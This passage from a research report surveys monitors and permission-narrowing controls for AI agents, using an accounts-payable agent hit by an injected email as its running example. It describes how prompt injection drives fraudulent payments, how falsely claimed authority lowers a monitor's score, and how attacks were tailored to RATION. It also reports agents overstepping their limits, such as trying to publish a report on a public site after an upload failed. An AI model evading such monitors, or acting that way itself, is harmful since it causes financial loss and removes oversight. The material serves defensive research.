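A threshold can stop working even if nobody changes the monitor. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small models, updated the models in twelve ways and retested the unchanged probes. Across 2,520 combinations of model, probe and update, the results depended heavily on the type of update.

| Update | Combinations where AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | Combinations where AUROC ended below 0.70 |
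|---|---|---|
| Quantization (storing the model's numbers less precisely) | 1.9% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, a low-cost training method | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA fine-tuning of a quantized model | 54% | 14% |

Probes for personal information were the most fragile, with a fall of at least 0.05 in 57 per cent of combinations, compared with 8 per cent for refusal probes. AUROC again understated the damage. For probes of high-stakes inputs, the median fall in AUROC was only 0.014, but the median detection rate at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate fell by nearly 12 percentage points.

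Duan found that fine-tuning usually moved the relevant signal within the activations instead of erasing it. Duan repaired outdated probes by running the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones. In a further test, this repaired all 111 outdated probes. A probe counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70, so a repaired probe may still need a new threshold.

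Tools and tasks can change too. A company that connects its agent to a new payment system could see false alarms jump even if it hasn't changed the model, as they did when Abbasi and colleagues hid the tool names from a detector.

Opoku and Banahene handle gradual change by giving past runs more weight the more they resemble current ones. They then calculate how many equally useful runs the weighted sample is worth:

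effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights.

Suppose the company has 100 harmless runs, but only 10 of them used the new payment system. If those 10 have a weight of 1 and the other 90 a weight of 0.1, the effective sample size is 19² / 10.9, or about 33. As a rough guide, that is too few to certify a 5 per cent budget, even though the company has more than the required 59 runs on file.

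Weighting old data can't correct for an update that changes the scores themselves. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026), which covers models that keep learning while in use, notes that a guarantee calibrated on the old scores does not carry over to the new ones. After such a change, the company must rescore a set of harmless tasks and set a new threshold.

### When attacks are rare

A company also needs to know how many of its alarms are real, which depends on how common attacks are. Suppose 100 of 100,000 tasks are compromised and the monitor detects 70 per cent of them. That gives 70 true alarms. The other 99,900 tasks are harmless, and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent per task adds 4,995 false alarms. The share of alarms that are true is

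70 / (70 + 4,995) = 1.4 per cent.

| False alarm rate per task | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 70 | 1.4% |
| 1% | 999 | 70 | 6.5% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 70 | 41% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 70 | 88% |

Detecting more attacks would hardly help, because even if the monitor caught all 100, only 2 per cent of its alarms would be true at the 5 per cent false-alarm rate.

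*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about network security. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging a test result without considering how rare the condition is. Axelsson imagined a small office whose computers produce a million log records a day, of which 20 come from intrusions. A detector with a detection rate of 70 per cent needs a false alarm rate as low as 1 in 100,000 for 58 per cent of its alarms to be true. Several detectors of the time had false alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times higher. Axelsson expected security staff to start ignoring a system whose alarms were mostly false.

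The same arithmetic applies to an automated access system, even though it doesn't lose patience. The monitor gives email 20 a score of 0.7. If that score is ten times as common in compromised tasks as in harmless ones, and 1 task in 1,000 is compromised, the probability of an attack is about 1 per cent, not 70 per cent.

An alarm is more likely to be true when attacks are more common. If a criminal group targeted the company and compromised 10,000 of the 100,000 tasks, the monitor with a 5 per cent false alarm rate would raise 7,000 true alarms and 4,500 false ones, so 61 per cent of its alarms would be true. A company that learns of such a campaign can therefore justify acting on lower scores for a while.

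The required accuracy can be worked out in the other direction, starting from the share of alarms that have to be true. For rare attacks,

highest acceptable false alarm rate ≈ share of tasks compromised × detection rate × (1 − share true) / share true.

Suppose an alarm ends the task, and the company wants at least half of its alarms to be true. If 1 task in 1,000 is compromised and the monitor detects 70 per cent of them, the false alarm rate can be at most about 0.07 per cent per task. Confirming this with 95 per cent confidence takes about 4,300 harmless tasks. If an alarm only turns payments into drafts for a person to release, the company might accept nine false alarms for every true one. The limit then rises to about 0.6 per cent, which takes about 470 harmless tasks to confirm.

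## Which permissions should be removed at which level of risk?

How many false alarms a company can tolerate depends on which permissions the agent loses each time. The company has to decide which permissions to remove before the task starts, because there is no time to debate the response when a risk score arrives mid-task.

### Subtracting from a fixed grant

The basic rule is a subtraction:

effective authority = granted authority − permissions forbidden at the current risk level.

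The company decides in advance which permissions to grant the agent. The risk level can only remove permissions from that set, so even a score of zero can't add one the company left out. Permissions removed at one level stay removed at every higher level, so a rising score never gives the agent more access.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, apply the same limit to agents that change as they work, for example by storing new memories or adding tools:

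active authority = proposed authority ∩ ceiling.

The symbol ∩ keeps only what appears on both sides. The user fixes the ceiling when granting access, and nothing later in the session can raise it. If software proposed letting the accounts-payable agent submit payments of up to 50,000 dollars, the formula would reduce the limit to the ceiling of 10,000. The system may shrink the active authority at any time, but it needs evidence of a kind specified in the grant before expanding it again.

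Zhang and Zhang prove that the agent then can't cause any protected effect beyond what the user authorized. The proof assumes that every protected action passes through the enforcement software, that the software has complete information about each action's effects, that authority passed to other agents also has a ceiling, and that the agent can't alter the software. The ceiling alone wouldn't block misuse within the agent's limit, such as the fraudulent payment of $9,400.

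*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires any reduction in permissions to reach every component that enforces them, including the identity service, because a component that is missed may keep applying the old permissions. *AIRGuard* (2026) also follows the subtract-only rule, since its risk label can tighten enforcement but never permit an action outside the task's authority.

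### What goes wrong when a low score grants access

Some systems add up several risk signals and allow an action if the total is low enough. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) compared this method with a rule that requires every mandatory check to pass, using 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent proposed to write a file. With the example weights and threshold, the total-score rule allowed 56 of the 63 actions that it should have blocked, and all 24 that it should have sent to a person.

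The rule failed because a single serious warning often wasn't enough to reach the threshold. Zabolotnii found the same flaw in the documentation of a company that sells evaluation tools. The introductory example there quarantines a message when a weighted sum reaches 0.6. An 85 per cent likelihood that the message is requesting a password or other credentials adds only 0.38, so the message avoids both quarantine and human review.

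When Zabolotnii tuned the total-score rule in hindsight, it matched the stricter rule on every case. If each yes-or-no signal is the only one to fire in at least one case, the two rules always agree exactly when the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. With a threshold that low, any single warning blocks the action, even if the other results are good.

A score can also be low because no detector covers the problem. On 124 further cases, which another company's model wrote blind, both rules allowed 35 of the 79 harmful actions for this reason.

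An attacker may also be able to influence the score. Zabolotnii cites a research system in which a language model rated tool calls out of 10 and held any call rated 3 or higher for human review. When the text falsely claimed the user's authority, the average rating of one harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7, and the rating fell below 3 in 12 of 30 runs. Under the subtract-only rule, an attacker who lowers the score can suppress a warning but can't gain a permission. If low scores granted access, lowering the score would also give the agent new permissions.

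Zabolotnii calls the underlying principle confidence asymmetry: low confidence may reduce an agent's autonomy, but high confidence doesn't exempt it from any check. A missing result from a mandatory check counts as a failure, so if the accounts-payable agent's monitor crashes or responds too late, the agent should lose permissions, as it would after a high risk score.

### Ranking the agent's permissions

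Surapani and colleagues list five factors that a risk score should weigh before a tool call:

- **Action risk** depends on what the call does, such as reading, deleting, sending or transferring money.
- **Resource risk** depends on what the call touches, such as regulated data or a financial account.
- **Context risk** rises when untrusted material may have influenced the call, as after email 20.
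- **Delegation risk** concerns how the agent got its authority, including whether that authority has expired or came from another organization.
- **Behavioural risk** rises when the sequence, number, destination or content of calls is unusual.

The company knows the action and resource risks before the task begins, so it can use them to decide the order in which the agent loses permissions. Context and behavioural risks change as the agent works, so the company can use them to determine the current risk level. Delegation risk is mostly settled at the start, but it can change if an approval expires during the task.

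A company can rank permissions by whether it can undo the actions they allow, how far the effects can spread, and how sensitive the data or money involved is. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) uses a similar ranking, with read-only tools at the lowest level and irreversible actions such as sending, deleting and paying at the highest.

When removing permissions, it is safer to go by the worst answer than to average the answers, which would recreate the problem with total scores. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) rates systems from 1 to 3 on autonomy, reversibility, reach and how often their policies change, and proposes mandatory controls when the weighted average is at least 2.5. With equal weights, a system with the worst ratings for reversibility and reach but the best for the other two would average (1 + 3 + 3 + 1) / 4 = 2 and avoid those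 controls.

The company also has to rank specific actions instead of whole tools. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) points out that one standing permission for a file tool can cover both listing files and deleting them. Surapani and colleagues recommend that an email tool distinguish drafting from sending and internal recipients from external ones. The accounts-payable company could likewise separate payments to bank accounts on file from payments to new ones.

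| Permission | Can the company undo it? | Reach | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send mail to a new outside address | No | Anyone | High if the ledger is attached |
| Pay a new bank account | Rarely | An unknown recipient | Up to 10,000 dollars |
| Write to a supplier on file | No | A known company | Moderate |
| Pay an account on file | Often, by asking the supplier | A known company | Up to 10,000 dollars |
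| Draft a payment | Yes | Inside the company | Low |
| Read the ledger | Nothing changes | Inside the company | High |
| Read the mailbox | Nothing changes | Inside the company | Moderate |

The agent should lose outside email before it loses access to the ledger, even though the ledger is the most sensitive thing it can read. Without outside email, it can't email a copy of the ledger to a stranger, but it can still use the ledger to look up suppliers, so more of its work can continue.

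### Levels for the accounts-payable agent

The table of levels is based on the ranking. Its scores are illustrative because the right cut-offs depend on the monitor and on the drawbacks of each response.

| Level | Monitor's score | What the agent loses | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Below 0.3 | Nothing | Everything in the grant |
| Guarded | 0.3 to below 0.5 | Payments to new accounts and mail to new addresses | Pay and write to suppliers on file |
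| Restricted | 0.5 to below 0.8 | All payments and all outside mail | Read the mailbox and ledger, and draft payments |
| Stopped | 0.8 or above | Everything, including its credentials | Nothing |

The score of 0.7 after email 20 puts the agent at the Restricted level. The Guarded level would also have stopped the fraudulent payment and the copy of the ledger, because both were going to new destinations.

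Surapani and colleagues would go further and require a person to reapprove every high-risk action, including payments and external messages, whatever the monitor's score. That would also stop the attack, but someone would have to approve all 40 payments in every task. As a compromise, the company could always require approval for payments to new accounts and use the risk levels for everything else.

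*OpenClaw PRISM* (2026), a security layer for agents, uses similar steps. At lower risk it adds a warning to the model's instructions, which removes no permissions. At higher risk it blocks high-risk tools, and above a further threshold it stops the agent from starting other agents.

### Deriving the thresholds from costs

A response is worth its cost if the probability of an attack is high enough. In an invented example, a successful attack costs the company $10,000, of which $8,000 comes from a ledger emailed outside the company and $2,000 from a small fraudulent payment. Removing the agent's permission to send email outside the company prevents the $8,000 loss, but costs $5 in extra work if there was no attack. Stopping the task prevents the whole loss, but costs $200 if there was no attack.

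With *p* as the probability of an attack, the expected costs are:

- do nothing: 10,000*p*
- remove outside mail: 2,000*p* + 5(1 − *p*)
- stop the task: 200(1 − *p*).

Removing outside mail costs less than doing nothing when

8,000*p* > 5(1 − *p*), so *p* > 5 / 8,005 = 0.06 per cent.

Stopping the task prevents another 2,000 dollars of loss but costs 195 dollars more if it was needless. It therefore beats removing outside mail when

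2,000*p* > 195(1 − *p*), so *p* > 195 / 2,195 = 8.9 per cent.

| Response | Expected cost at 0.03% | At 1.4% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | **$3** | $140 | $2,000 |
| Remove outside mail | $6 | **$33** | $404 |
| Stop the task | $200 | $197 | **$160** |

An alarm that is true only 1.4 per cent of the time, as in the earlier example of rare attacks, therefore justifies removing outside mail but not stopping the task. If stopping were the only response available, it would be worthwhile only when the alarm had more than about a 2 per cent chance of being true. The company would then be right to ignore this alarm, at an expected cost of 140 dollars, compared with 33 dollars if it could remove outside mail.

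The same method can set the threshold for each further level. Suppose the Restricted level, which also removes payments, prevents 99 per cent of the loss and costs 20 dollars when applied needlessly, because a person has to release the drafts. Compared with removing only outside mail, it prevents another 1,900 dollars of loss and adds 15 dollars of needless cost, so it is worthwhile when the risk is above 15 / 1,915, or about 0.8 per cent. Stopping the task would prevent only another 100 dollars of loss and add 180 dollars of needless cost, so it is worthwhile only when the risk is above 180 / 280, or about 64 per cent. The more harm a partial restriction prevents, the more certain the company has to be before stopping the task.

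These thresholds are probabilities of an attack, but a monitor's score usually isn't a probability. In the earlier calculation, a score of 0.7 meant about a 1 per cent probability of an attack. This justifies the Restricted level because it is above the 0.8 per cent threshold and well below the 64 per cent threshold. The company would have to convert the other cut-offs in its table in the same way, using its own attack rate and the monitor's record.

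With these figures, the agent can keep outside mail only while the monitor is working. If 1 task in 1,000 is compromised, the probability of an attack before any monitoring is 0.1 per cent, which exceeds the 0.06 per cent threshold. A monitor that detects 70 per cent of attacks with a 5 per cent false alarm rate lowers that probability to about 0.03 per cent when it raises no alarm. If the monitor fails, the probability returns to 0.1 per cent, and the company should remove outside mail until the monitor works again.

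The calculation treats a 1 per cent chance of losing 10,000 dollars as equivalent to a certain loss of 100 dollars. That is reasonable for a loss the company can absorb many times over. It is a poor guide when the loss could close the company, and in that case always prohibiting the action is better than setting a risk threshold.

### When a model judge is uncertain

A system can also tighten its controls when the model assessing a request has low confidence in its assessment. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems* (Fleming, Kundu and Kompella, 2025) proposes this for tasks that no existing policy covers. The design builds on task-based access control, which grants permissions only for the duration of one task.

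The agent describes its goal to a language model that acts as judge. The judge drafts the set of permissions the task needs and combines the risk scores of the tools involved, for instance by taking the highest. It also estimates its own uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1. The system sends the request to a person if

risk > risk limit **or** uncertainty > uncertainty limit.

In one example, an agent asks to isolate a compromised database and restore a replacement from a backup. Changing the firewall has a risk of 9.5 out of 10 and restoring the backup has a risk of 7, so the combined risk is 9.5, above the limit of 8. The judge's uncertainty is 0.75, above the limit of 0.6. Exceeding either limit is enough to require human approval. A security analyst approves the plan, and the agent receives a token that lasts ten minutes. In the other example, an agent asks to count new sales leads and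 post the total in a chat channel. The risk is 3 and the uncertainty is 0.1, so the system approves the request automatically.

The word "or" means that a low figure for either risk or uncertainty can't cancel out a high figure for the other. But the proposal breaks the subtract-only rule when both figures are low, because the judge then grants permissions that no person has approved for that task. A company could correct this by deciding beforehand the most access it will allow and keeping the judge's draft within that limit.

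Fleming and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses:

- The judge's uncertainty may not match how often it is wrong. A judge that is confidently wrong would pass the uncertainty check.
- Each tool's risk score is static, so it doesn't respond to an attack in progress.
- An agent could word its task description so as to manipulate the judge into granting too much.
- Running a language model delays the decision. Reusing earlier approvals for identical requests would help, but not with new tasks.
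- Too many requests for approval would tire the analysts who review them.

Fleming and colleagues suggest estimating uncertainty by running the judge several times, or several different judges, and measuring how much the answers differ. This can reveal an unstable judgment but not a mistake that every run repeats. They illustrate the design with the two examples but don't test it.

The judge also decides at the start of a task, before the accounts-payable agent has opened any email. To respond to email 20, the system would have to run the judge again during the task. The company could then use high uncertainty to move the agent up a risk level while waiting for a person or a better monitor.

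### Restoring access

If the level simply followed the score, the agent would regain its permissions as soon as the score fell. A low score would then be restoring access by itself. A safer system lets the level rise automatically but holds it there until a separate decision releases it:

new level = the higher of the old level and the level for the current score.

Zhang and Zhang distinguish evidence for that decision by whether the session can produce it with its current authority. Successful tests, a low error rate or a clean record, which an agent can often produce itself, may show that the agent is reliable, but they can't guarantee any limit on an attack below the original ceiling. A tighter guarantee requires evidence the session can't produce with that authority, such as confirmation from an outside system, an assessment by an independently controlled evaluator or a new approval from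 a person.

For the accounts-payable agent, 20 harmless drafts would be the weaker kind of evidence. A payments clerk could get better evidence by calling the supplier on a number already on file. If email 20 turns out to be an attack, the clerk should also restart the agent at email 21 without the hidden text in its working memory.

Zabolotnii ties each approval to the exact input, output, context, rules and software that the reviewer examined. If any of these changes before the agent acts, the approval lapses, so a clerk's approval of a draft wouldn't cover a later version with a different account number. If no qualified reviewer responds by the deadline, the system postpones or stops the action and never approves it by default.

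Waiting for a person to restore access may not be worth the delay when the restriction is minor. The company could restore permissions automatically when it can undo most of the damage from a mistake. For example, the agent could regain permission to pay accounts on file after a period of low scores, but need the clerk to restore its permission to pay new accounts.

The threshold for automatically restoring a permission needs to be lower than the threshold for removing it. Suppose the system removes the agent's permission to make payments at a risk score of 0.5, and four successive emails score 0.52, 0.47, 0.53 and 0.48. With a single threshold, the agent would regain the permission after the second and fourth emails, and either time would be enough for an attack because a fraudulent payment takes only one call. If the permission returned only after the score had stayed below 0.3 for ten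 emails, the agent would remain restricted throughout. The gap between the thresholds should be larger than the normal variation in scores for harmless work. A wider gap makes permissions switch on and off less often, but it also makes each false alarm last longer.

Some systems restore access after a fixed time. In *OpenClaw PRISM*, each risk entry expires, so an old alarm doesn't restrict a session forever. This limits the disruption from a false alarm, but the danger may still be present when the entry expires.

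### A cooldown after repeated refusals

*Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) gives each request a risk score from 0 to 100, using fixed rules instead of a machine-learning monitor. By default, it approves requests that score up to 39, sends those that score 40 to 69 to a person, and denies the rest. Three denials within ten minutes trigger a cooldown that blocks all of the agent's requests for five minutes, even if other requests were approved between the denials.

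Even after the cooldown, the protocol adds 15 points to each request from an agent with at least three denials in the past 24 hours. In one experiment, injected instructions led an agent to request several money transfers, which triggered a cooldown. An hour later, weather queries scored 15 and user-profile requests scored 30, both still low enough for automatic approval. A system audit, which had scored 60 and needed human review before the attack, now scored 75, and the protocol denied it.

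Legitimate work can also trigger the cooldown. Fernandez tested a small language model, DeepSeek-R1 8B, by hiding instructions in a weather tool's results. The model twice tried to send money to an attacker, and the protocol denied both transfers. It then denied a legitimate transfer of 50 dollars to a savings account, because the score depended on the type of action and account, not the amount or recipient. This mistaken denial was the third, which triggered the cooldown. The test treated every account as restricted, and Fernandez notes that a normal deployment would refer a savings transfer to a person.

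Fernandez describes a broader problem called cooldown leakage, in which denials for one permission block unrelated ones. Three refused payments would stop the accounts-payable agent from reading its mailbox. An earlier version of the scoring had a similar fault. After an agent made eleven harmless requests for public data, the score of an unrelated transfer rose from 50 to 70, changing the outcome from human review to denial. The newer version measures request rates separately for each combination of agent, permission and resource, but the cooldown still applies to the whole agent. Separate cooldowns would come closer to narrowing the agent's access.

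Fernandez suggests a cooldown shorter than 300 seconds for faster recovery from clusters of false alarms, or at least 600 seconds for stronger containment. Neither suits the accounts-payable agent well. Its whole task takes 320 seconds, so the default cooldown would nearly double the time to finish. The fraudulent payment takes only one call, so a rule that waits for three denials would act too late unless another rule had already refused that payment.

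Mistaken refusals are an important drawback of any of these rules, but Surapani and colleagues observe that studies almost always leave them out. Fernandez does report them. In a test of 20 requests at five threshold settings, no request that the default settings approved became a denial. Fernandez also counts no mistaken refusals among the low-risk tools after the simulated attack, and treats the denial of the system audit as intended. That denial would still obstruct an administrator who needed the audit to investigate the attack.

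## Does narrowing access reduce harm, and what does it cost in finished work?

In 2026, several research groups tested systems that check an agent's calls against its task. These systems prevented most attacks in nearly all their benchmarks. It is much less clear that live risk scores contributed, because most of the protection seems to have come from fixed rules. None of the tests compared narrowing an agent's permissions after an alarm with just blocking the suspicious call.

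### Measuring benefit and cost

A detection rate doesn't show whether the response to an alarm prevents harm, or how much work it disrupts. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that do, originally for the image recognition in drones and self-driving cars. Each is an average over representative cases:

- safety gain = safety with the monitor − safety without it
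- residual hazard = safety of a perfect system − safety with the monitor
- availability cost = work done without the monitor − work done with it.

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored system.

For an agent, each successful attack could count as one unit of harm and each finished task as one unit of work. In one test of the agent guard AIRGuard, attack success fell from 18 to 6 per cent, while the share of harmless tasks the agent finished fell from 94 to 76 per cent. That gives a safety gain of 0.12 and a residual hazard of 0.06 per attack, and an availability cost of 0.18 per harmless task.

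These figures can't be compared directly, because attacks are rarer than harmless tasks. If 100 of a company's 100,000 tasks are compromised, the guard prevents 12 successful attacks and leaves about 18,000 harmless tasks unfinished, or 1,500 per attack prevented. If an attack costs $10,000, the guard is worthwhile only if an unfinished task costs less than about $6.70.

Combining monitors can also reduce availability. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applied the three measures to vision-based landing, where the image model made errors on about 20 per cent of images. All the monitors together correctly rejected about half of the sources of error, with an availability cost of about 0.3.

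### When accurate detection makes an agent worse

Gao separates the benefit of intervening from the accuracy of an alarm, and cites a study in which intervening on a good detector's predictions did damage. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, the critic, to predict during a task whether an agent would fail, and it reached an AUROC of 0.94. When the predicted probability of failure exceeded 0.6, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it retry, or kept the action and added a warning.

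On 100 questions from HotPotQA, even the mildest version of the intervention did not improve success rates. GLM-4.7's rate stayed at 70 per cent, Qwen-3-8B's fell from 57 to 55 per cent, and MiniMax-M2.1's fell from 64 to 38.5 per cent.

An intervention can rescue a task that would have failed or disrupt one that would have succeeded. With *p* as the failure rate without intervention, *r* as the share of failing tasks it rescues and *d* as the share of successful tasks it disrupts,

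change in success rate = *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*.

Intervening raises the success rate only if *p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*), where *p* is the agent's failure rate without intervention, *r* is the share of failing tasks that the intervention rescues, and *d* is the share of successful tasks that it disrupts. In a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, a household-robot simulation, the agent failed 89 per cent of the time, and the intervention rescued 12 per cent of failing tasks and disrupted 56 per cent of successful ones. The formula predicted a small gain because the failure rate was above the break-even point of 82 per cent. In the full test of 202 tasks, success rose from 5.8 to 8.6 per cent with the best version of the intervention.

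Vasudev and colleagues also intervened at random moments, as often as the critic did. Qwen-3-8B answered 57 per cent of the HotPotQA questions correctly with no intervention, 51 per cent when the critic chose the moments and 49 per cent when they were random. Most of the loss therefore came from interrupting the agent, whatever the timing. Even a perfect critic that intervened only in failing tasks would have added only 4 to 8 percentage points.

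The formula treats every failed task as equally bad, but a successful attack can do far more harm than a disrupted harmless task. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the accounts-payable agent's tasks is compromised and narrowing stops the attack in 70 per cent of those. If disrupting a harmless task were as bad as a successful attack, narrowing would be worthwhile only until it disrupted about 0.07 per cent of harmless tasks. If an attack costs 10,000 dollars and a disruption costs 20, because a person has to release the drafts, narrowing is worthwhile until it disrupts about 35 per cent of harmless tasks.

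The study concerned ordinary failures, and its interventions didn't remove any permissions. But its results suggest that agents may react badly to interruptions, which could also be a problem when narrowing access. Nearly all the damage in the study came from interventions in the first two steps. Undoing a single action often made the agent abandon a correct answer and start an unnecessary search.

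A refused call could also push an agent towards something more dangerous. Anthropic describes an incident in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In one *RATION* test, the web page the user had asked for didn't exist. In 83 per cent of runs without a defence, the agent did something unsafe, such as trying addresses nobody had asked it to visit. A withdrawn permission may look much like a failed upload or a missing page to an agent, so narrowing access could make some tasks less safe.

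### AIRGuard

*AIRGuard* places a guard between the agent and its tools. The guard handles each proposed call in five steps:

1. It translates the call into a standard form that gives the type of action, the target, the expected effect and the document or other resource that prompted it.
2. It checks whether the authority for the task covers that action and target. This authority has to come from a trusted source, so a web page or an email can't grant it.
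3. For sensitive calls, it estimates the likely side effects and assigns a risk label, such as low, ambiguous or high.
4. It chooses a response, which can be to allow or log the call, ask the user, inspect the call further, run it in isolation or block it. Under the subtract-only rule, the risk label can only make this response stricter.
5. It records the call and its outcome. If the agent has read a secret, for example, a later attempt to send data over the network can get a stricter response.

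The evaluation used two benchmarks. DTAP-150 has 100 malicious and 50 harmless tasks in areas such as finance, law and programming. AgentTrap has 91 attacks, many of them hidden in add-on skills and helper files, and 50 harmless tasks. Each cell shows the result without a defence, then with AIRGuard.

| Model | DTAP-150: attacks that succeeded | DTAP-150: harmless tasks finished | AgentTrap: attacks that succeeded | AgentTrap: harmless tasks finished |
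|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% → 6% | 94% → 76% | 20.9% → 3.3% | 88% → 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% → 1% | 90% → 72% | 36.3% → 5.5% | 88% → 84% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 22% → 4% | 86% → 75% | 13.2% → 8.8% | 94% → 90% |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 27% → 3% | 90% → 78% | 63.7% → 9.9% | 94% → 94% |

Two competing defences, ARGUS and MELON, let through 1 to 7 per cent of the DTAP-150 attacks, about as many as AIRGuard, but agents using them finished only 42 to 60 per cent of the harmless tasks. On AgentTrap, MELON usually let the agent finish slightly more work than AIRGuard did, but it also let through two to five times as many attacks.

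Enforcing AIRGuard's policy outside the model reduced attack success much more than putting the policy in the model's instructions. With GPT-5.4-mini on DTAP-150, attack success fell from 22 to 17 per cent when the policy was only in the instructions, and to 4 per cent when the guard enforced it.

The results don't show how much the risk label contributed. In several published case records, AIRGuard stopped the attack because the task's authority covered reading, writing and responding but not running programs. This fixed rule would have worked without any risk estimate. In one of these cases, the agent reported that it couldn't complete the task. *AIRGuard* lists consistent use of its risk simulation as future work.

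Better risk estimates could still help. Of the 17 AgentTrap attacks that succeeded against the two GPT models despite AIRGuard, 11 succeeded because the guard didn't recognize the decisive action as dangerous. The evaluation doesn't report how long the checks took.

### RATION

*RATION* sets most of its limits before the task begins. A language model reads the user's request and extracts firm constraints, such as a named recipient, a maximum payment or a maximum number of emails. It also assigns the task to a category, which has its own list of permitted tools and its own thresholds for the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change data or contact a third party, and the amount of text processed. Each threshold is the 95th percentile of past harmless runs in that category.

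During the task, ordinary software enforces these limits. It blocks calls that break a firm constraint or use an unlisted tool, but only prompts the agent to reconsider a call that exceeds an activity threshold.

The researchers tested GPT-5.4 on DTap, the larger benchmark platform behind DTAP-150, and GPT-4.1 on the other three benchmarks. In each cell, the result without a defence again comes first.

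| Benchmark | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks finished | Tasks finished while under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 80.7% → 80.4% | 65.7% → 69.1% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 68.3% → 63.3% | 55.1% → 57.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.0% | 86.0% → 83.6% | 58.2% → 76.9% |
| ASB | 46.8% → 0.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% |

The loss of finished work was small and within the margin of error on all four benchmarks. Tool Filter, a much blunter defence, restricts which tools the agent may use. On DTap it lowered the attack success rate further, to 11.2 per cent, but the agent finished only 29 per cent of harmless tasks. On AgentDyn it stopped every attack, but the agent finished no tasks.

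*RATION* reports overhead in tokens, not seconds; total token use rose by a third in DTap's telecom tasks. Attackers who tailored their text to RATION raised their success rate on those tasks from 6.4 to as much as 15.7 per cent, mainly by exploiting tool descriptions, which its designers had assumed were trustworthy. Restoring the original descriptions reduced the rate to 1.2 per cent.

The researchers also switched on the controls one after another, which shows what each added.

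| Controls in use | Telecom: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: harmless tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% | 68.3% |
| Firm constraints | 14.7% | 9.1% | 65.0% |
| Firm constraints and tool list | 6.4% | 5.9% | 70.0% |
| All, including activity thresholds | 6.4% | 1.4% | 63.3% |

The activity thresholds are the part of RATION most like a live risk score. In the telecom tasks, they prevented no further attacks. On AgentDyn, they prevented another 4.5 attacks per 100, but the agent finished about 7 fewer harmless tasks per 100. That drop is uncertain because its margin of error is about 12 points.

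#### Raising the threshold after a warning

RATION raises a threshold by half after each intervention. This makes sense for harmless work, because the thresholds are set so that about 1 in 20 harmless runs exceeds any given one.

Asking the agent to reconsider and then raising its limit is a poor choice for a task under attack. Suppose the accounts-payable agent may make 90 calls that change data or contact outsiders. If hidden text drives it past that limit, the system asks it to reconsider and raises the limit to 135. The agent can now draft and submit 22 more payments, and the only check before that was a request to a model the attacker may control. This breaks the subtract-only rule, because a sign of danger has increased the agent's authority. The firm constraints still apply, so the damage depends on how much they cover.

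The company could instead raise only the thresholds for total calls and text, and keep the limit on payments and outside mail until a person has checked the task. The test of separate controls switched all the thresholds on or off together, so it doesn't show whether the increase helped or hurt.

Activity thresholds would miss the attack in email 20 because a fraudulent payment and one email to a stranger add at most three calls to the 80 needed to draft and submit 40 payments. A firm constraint could stop the fraudulent payment if the user's request limited payments to accounts on file.

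### Hiding risky tools until the agent needs them

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* proposes causal gating, in which the agent can't call a risky tool until the task requires it and a trusted step has authorized it. Each tool has a description of the facts it needs, the facts it produces, its risk level and any authorization it requires. At every step, the system looks for the sequence of tools that reaches the goal with the lowest score:

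score = number of tools + λ × total risk.

A medium-risk tool counts as 1 and a high-risk tool as 4. λ sets how strongly the system avoids risk. The system then shows the agent only the next tool in the sequence. If that tool is risky and lacks authorization, the system instead shows a tool that can obtain it, such as one that confirms a recipient.

The main test used 100 simulated tools, 182 tasks and a scripted agent that obeyed every hidden instruction if the necessary tool was visible.

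| Tools visible to the agent | Average number of risky tools visible | Hidden instructions that succeeded | Tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 26 | 100% | 100% |
| Tools it could use at that moment | 1.51 | 75% | 100% |
| Next tool needed, ignoring risk | 0.20 | 25% | 100% |
| Causal gating, λ = 2 | 0.18 | 0% | 100% |
| Causal gating, λ = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0% | 89% |

At the lower setting, the system tended to choose shortcuts that relied on risky tools it couldn't get authorization to use. Half of the tasks that required authorization then failed.

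The researchers repeated the 80 most safety-relevant tasks with seven commercial and open models. Hidden instructions triggered a risky call in 25 per cent of trials when the system did not account for risk, but in none with causal gating. All the models finished the tasks that required authorization. Causal gating used 17 per cent more tokens, and the study doesn't report delay in seconds.

The models' identical 25 per cent rate may reflect the test more than the models. Where possible, the test forced the model to choose a tool at each step, and the method that ignored risk often showed it only one tool. A model that would otherwise have refused may have had to choose that tool.

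Causal gating also doesn't prevent an agent from misusing a tool after authorization. The accounts-payable agent has to submit payments to do its job, so the payment tool would become visible. The gate would stop the $9,400 payment only if the authorization were limited to a particular bank account and couldn't come from hidden text. The method uses fixed risk labels rather than a live score. It expands access as the agent obtains authorizations, whereas a monitor would reduce access in response to suspicion.

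### Repeated denials in Claude Code

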